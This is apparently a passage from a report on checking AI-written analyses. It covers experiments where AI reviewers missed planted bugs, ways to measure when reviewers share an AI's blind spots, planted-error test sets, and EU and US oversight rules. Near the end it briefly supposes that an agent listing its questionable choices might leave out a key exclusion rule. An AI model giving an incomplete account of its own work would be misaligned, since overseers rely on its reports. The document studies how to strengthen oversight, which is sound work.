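If an AI reviews another AI's work without being told what the work is for, it can only judge whether the work looks normal. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, tested how much this matters in three small experiments on code. Each experiment used five short functions, each with one planted bug. AI models reviewed every function five times without being told what rule the function should follow. Zietsman also wrote tests in advance, each giving an example of correct behaviour that a computer could check the code against.

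Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run of the first experiment. In the second, where each bug broke a convention of a particular trade, Claude always found three and found a fourth in four runs out of five, but it never found the last, a wrong method of estimating interest rates between known points. In all five reviews of that function, Claude questioned whether the data were in order, then called the calculation correct. Similarly, the assistant in the job-training example raised a concern about the sample size but passed over the exclusion rule.

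The third experiment used four models, two of them from the Claude family. In all 20 reviews, the models missed the medical coding rule that a code for the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis. Another function had swapped the fuel reserves required for jets and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this every time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated in all five runs that the swapped figures were the official ones.

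Zietsman's tests caught every bug, but that means little, because Zietsman wrote them to catch those bugs. The experiments are also tiny, and newer models may know these rules. But as Zietsman points out, the problem is worst for unpublished rules, which training data can't supply. The meaning of a missing earnings record in this programme is one such rule.

A written criterion helps AI reviewers too. In a first run of the second experiment, comments in the code happened to state the correct conventions, and Zietsman had to remove them because the model could compare the code with the comments. If the council wrote down that people with no earnings record usually have no job, the reviewers' assistant might well flag the exclusion rule.

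An assistant can help with the wording. Zietsman cites a study at BMW in which staff said having AI draft such tests often saved a full day per feature. But the assistant shouldn't decide whose earnings count, because checking the report against a wrong criterion would only confirm the mistake.

People can write a wrong criterion too, so reviewers need to be free to object to the criteria as well as the report.

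### Why the second checker starts from the data

In the fifth step, the blind checker produces a new figure instead of giving an opinion on the old one. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, explain why this difference matters. They studied quality control for data labels, where a manager can keep asking people or AI models whether an existing label is right, or pay for a new one.

Suppose 80% of rules like the council's are sound, and a reviewer approves a sound rule 90% of the time. If reviewers independently approve 20% of bad rules, two approvals raise the chance that a rule is sound from 80% to about 99%. But if a shared bias makes them approve 90% of bad rules too, the chance stays at 80% after two approvals or twenty. Yang and colleagues prove that a method that wrongly assumes independence can give a wrong label a probability near 100% in this way.

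They also work out when a new label can separate a correct answer from a popular mistake. Their system keeps track of both possibilities and decides after each judgement whether to accept the label, ask again, get a new label or send the case to a final arbiter. In simulations where shared bias made repeated inspections unreliable, it reduced the combined cost of checking and mistakes by 4.65% on average, a small gain over a system that already allowed for bias but tracked it separately from correctness. The labels in these simulations had only two possible values.

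An average calculated from the enrolment list could settle the matter for the council, but the second checker must calculate it without using the shared assistant. A third opinion on whether the exclusion rule is reasonable may not help at all.

### Planting errors

To find out how much a team misses, an organisation needs material whose flaws it already knows. Ghanem proposes a test set that includes flaws the AI made itself, flaws from other sources and some work with no flaws at all. Comparing the reviewers' performance on the two kinds of flaws gives the coincident-failure ratio:

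coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the AI's own flaws / miss rate on other flaws

A ratio of 1 means that the reviewers catch the AI's flaws as reliably as anyone else's. A higher ratio means that they tend to fail where the AI fails, and a ratio below 1 means that they are better at catching the AI's flaws than other flaws.

A statistician can insert the other flaws by hand or take them from old reports by human analysts, but the AI's own mistakes are harder to collect. If the organisation uses mistakes that its reviewers have already caught, it will leave out the ones they miss. Asking the agent to insert errors on purpose won't work either, because it may easily recognise an error it made deliberately. It is better to give the agent invented data with a known answer, such as that a programme lowers earnings by $200 a month, and keep the reports that get the answer wrong.

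Suppose a team reviews 40 of the agent's own flaws and 40 others. It misses 12 of the agent's own (30%) and 6 of the others (15%), a ratio of 2. If 10% of the agent's reports contain one of its own flaws, 3% of all its reports will reach the council with that flaw undetected. If the team's misses were independent of the agent's errors, only 1.5% would.

Forty flaws of each kind aren't enough to be sure. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 0.8 to 4.8, so the team might miss the agent's flaws slightly less often than other flaws, or nearly five times as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true increase from 15% to 30%, the organisation would need about 120 flaws of each kind. Detecting a ratio of 1.5 would take more than 400 of each. These figures assume each flaw is an independent test, so the organisation would need more if several flaws share a report or the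 same few people review everything.

Ghanem also recommends a separate ratio for each type of flaw, and new measurements whenever the organisation changes its model. Five types of flaw would raise the number needed from 120 of each kind to 600. A council that commissions twenty reports a year can't do this alone, but a group of cities or an outside auditor could build a shared test set. They would have to keep it secret and replace it regularly, because reviewers and AI developers could learn the answers.

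A small team can still learn something useful from its plain miss rate. If it misses 15 of 30 planted errors, its true miss rate is probably between a third and two-thirds, which is precise enough to show that its review isn't working.

### What the ratio can hide

The ratio can be high even when the author and checker don't share a model. In the earlier example of an AI author and a human checker who never consulted an AI, 4.6% of tasks had an undetected flaw, compared with the 3% expected if their errors were independent. The ratio is about 1.5 only because both did worse on hard tasks.

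The organisation could separate the two causes by randomly assigning some reviewers to work without the assistant. The results might look like these invented ones:

| Reviewers | Miss rate on the AI's own flaws | Miss rate on other flaws | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 24% | 20% | 1.2 |
| With the assistant | 30% | 10% | 3.0 |

Here reviewers with the assistant miss half as many of the other flaws but more of the AI's own. The first column is the one that matters because an AI agent writes all the real reports, and on that measure the assistant does harm. An organisation that tested only hand-planted errors would wrongly conclude that the assistant was a great help.

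The ratio can also rise without anyone missing more flaws. If the assistant had left the first miss rate at 24% and halved the second, the ratio would have doubled to 2.4. Anyone reporting the ratio should therefore include both miss rates. They should also include how often the team rejected flawless work, because a team could avoid missing any flaws by rejecting everything.

### Testing the whole procedure

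The simplest test of the full procedure is to randomly assign half of the test reports to it and half to ordinary review. The organisation can then compare missed flaws, false alarms and hours of work. If ordinary review misses 30% of flaws and the full procedure misses 15%, the organisation would again need about 120 flawed reports in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

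Even a clear success wouldn't show which steps were responsible. An organisation could find out by dropping one step at a time, starting with the most expensive. It could also reverse the order of the second and third steps for some reviewers, so they see the assistant's verdict before recording their own. Ghanem predicts this will raise their coincident-failure ratio, and says the prediction is wrong if the order makes no measurable difference.

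Between tests, a team can check its everyday records for warning signs. Ghanem suggests tracking how many decisions include a human judgement made before the AI's, and how often reviewers overrule the AI. If audits show that the agent gets one report in ten wrong but reviewers have approved the last hundred, they have probably stopped reviewing.

### What the rules require

The two best-known sets of rules on this kind of checking probably don't cover the job-training report, but they show how far regulators have gone. The first is the EU's AI Act. In the European Commission's text, *Article 14* requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the Act's name for over-reliance, and to disregard or reverse the system's output.

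A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that finds a wanted face in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum work if the two-person check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

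None of these duties apply yet. The EU originally set them to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law moved the date for this category of system to December 2, 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The amending law took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

The second set of rules comes from American bank regulators, who ask for "effective challenge" of the quantitative models that banks use, for example to predict loan losses. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes this as critical analysis by people with enough expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. Israel's devil's advocate unit had lost much of that standing by 2023.

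This guidance is weaker than it sounds. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued it in April 2026 to replace their 2011 version, and it states that banks won't face criticism from supervisors merely for not following it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, the kinds most likely to write a report. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a separate framework for those systems. There, the OCC (2026) suggests that riskier uses may deserve more direct human oversight and more independent validation. But the framework sets no new requirements for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the OCC's term for AI in general.)

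Neither Article 14 nor the April guidance settles whether two checkers may consult the same model. The word "separately" in Article 14 suggests that each person must make their own check, but the article doesn't specify what tools they may use or whether the second person may know the first's conclusion. Both people also start from a match that the same system proposed, as the FBI's examiners did with Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint.

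The American guidance comes closer to the problem when it warns that several models can fail together if they rely on common assumptions, data or methods. But it applies that warning only to the models a bank uses, not to the people who check them. An expert with no stake in a model could seem objective enough and still use the same AI assistant as its developer. An organisation that wants to prevent this will have to write its own rule, such as requiring the second checker to use either no AI or a different model, and to record which.

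### Which work deserves the full procedure

Suppose the full procedure adds 12 hours of staff time to each report, at $50 an hour. If 20 of every 100 reports have a serious flaw, and the procedure reduces the share of these that reviewers miss from 30% to 15%, reviewers catch three more of them. For 100 reports, the extra 1,200 hours cost $60,000, or $20,000 for each additional flawed report caught.

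Spending $20,000 to catch a mistake in the job-training report would be worthwhile. If the council renewed the programme for another 200 people and it again left them $200 a month worse off on average, they would lose $40,000 a month in total. But it would make no sense to spend that much checking a report on the council's printers.

Reviewers' attention is also limited. Ghanem cites research showing that people, even experts, gradually stop checking a system that is usually right, and that training doesn't fix this. They became more alert again when the system's reliability varied. Planted errors might therefore keep reviewers alert as well as measure how well they check. Filling in six steps of paperwork for every minor document would probably make them less alert, and the procedure could become as empty as many of the double checks in the Sydney hospital.

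Ghanem decides how closely people should supervise an action by considering how much harm a mistake would do, how fast the decision must be made, whether an independent check exists and whether an attacker could influence the outcome. But the most important question is whether someone can undo the action. A team can safely let an AI agent change a website if automatic tests cover the change and anyone can reverse it within a minute. The council could cancel the training programme later, but it couldn't give people back the months they had spent earning less.

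When there is too much work to review properly, Ghanem expects a careful audit of a sample to catch more flaws than a quick approval of everything. This hypothesis is untested, and whether it holds depends on how the team picks the sample. Suppose a team has time to study 10 items out of 100 and catches 80% of the flaws in those. If it picks the items at random, it catches about 8% of all the flaws, and skimming all 100 would do better if it caught more than that. If the team instead picks the ten riskiest items and they contain half of the serious flaws, it catches 40% of the serious flaws. A random sample is still useful for estimating how often the agent makes mistakes, which helps the team decide whether to stop using it.

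The council could apply the steps that take less work, such as written criteria and a log of AI use, to every report that supports a decision. It could save the blind check for reports on decisions that commit a lot of money or affect people in ways the council can't reverse. Whoever sorts the reports shouldn't rely on the agent's description of what is risky. The exclusion rule looked like routine data cleaning, so an agent asked to list its most questionable choices might easily have left it out.
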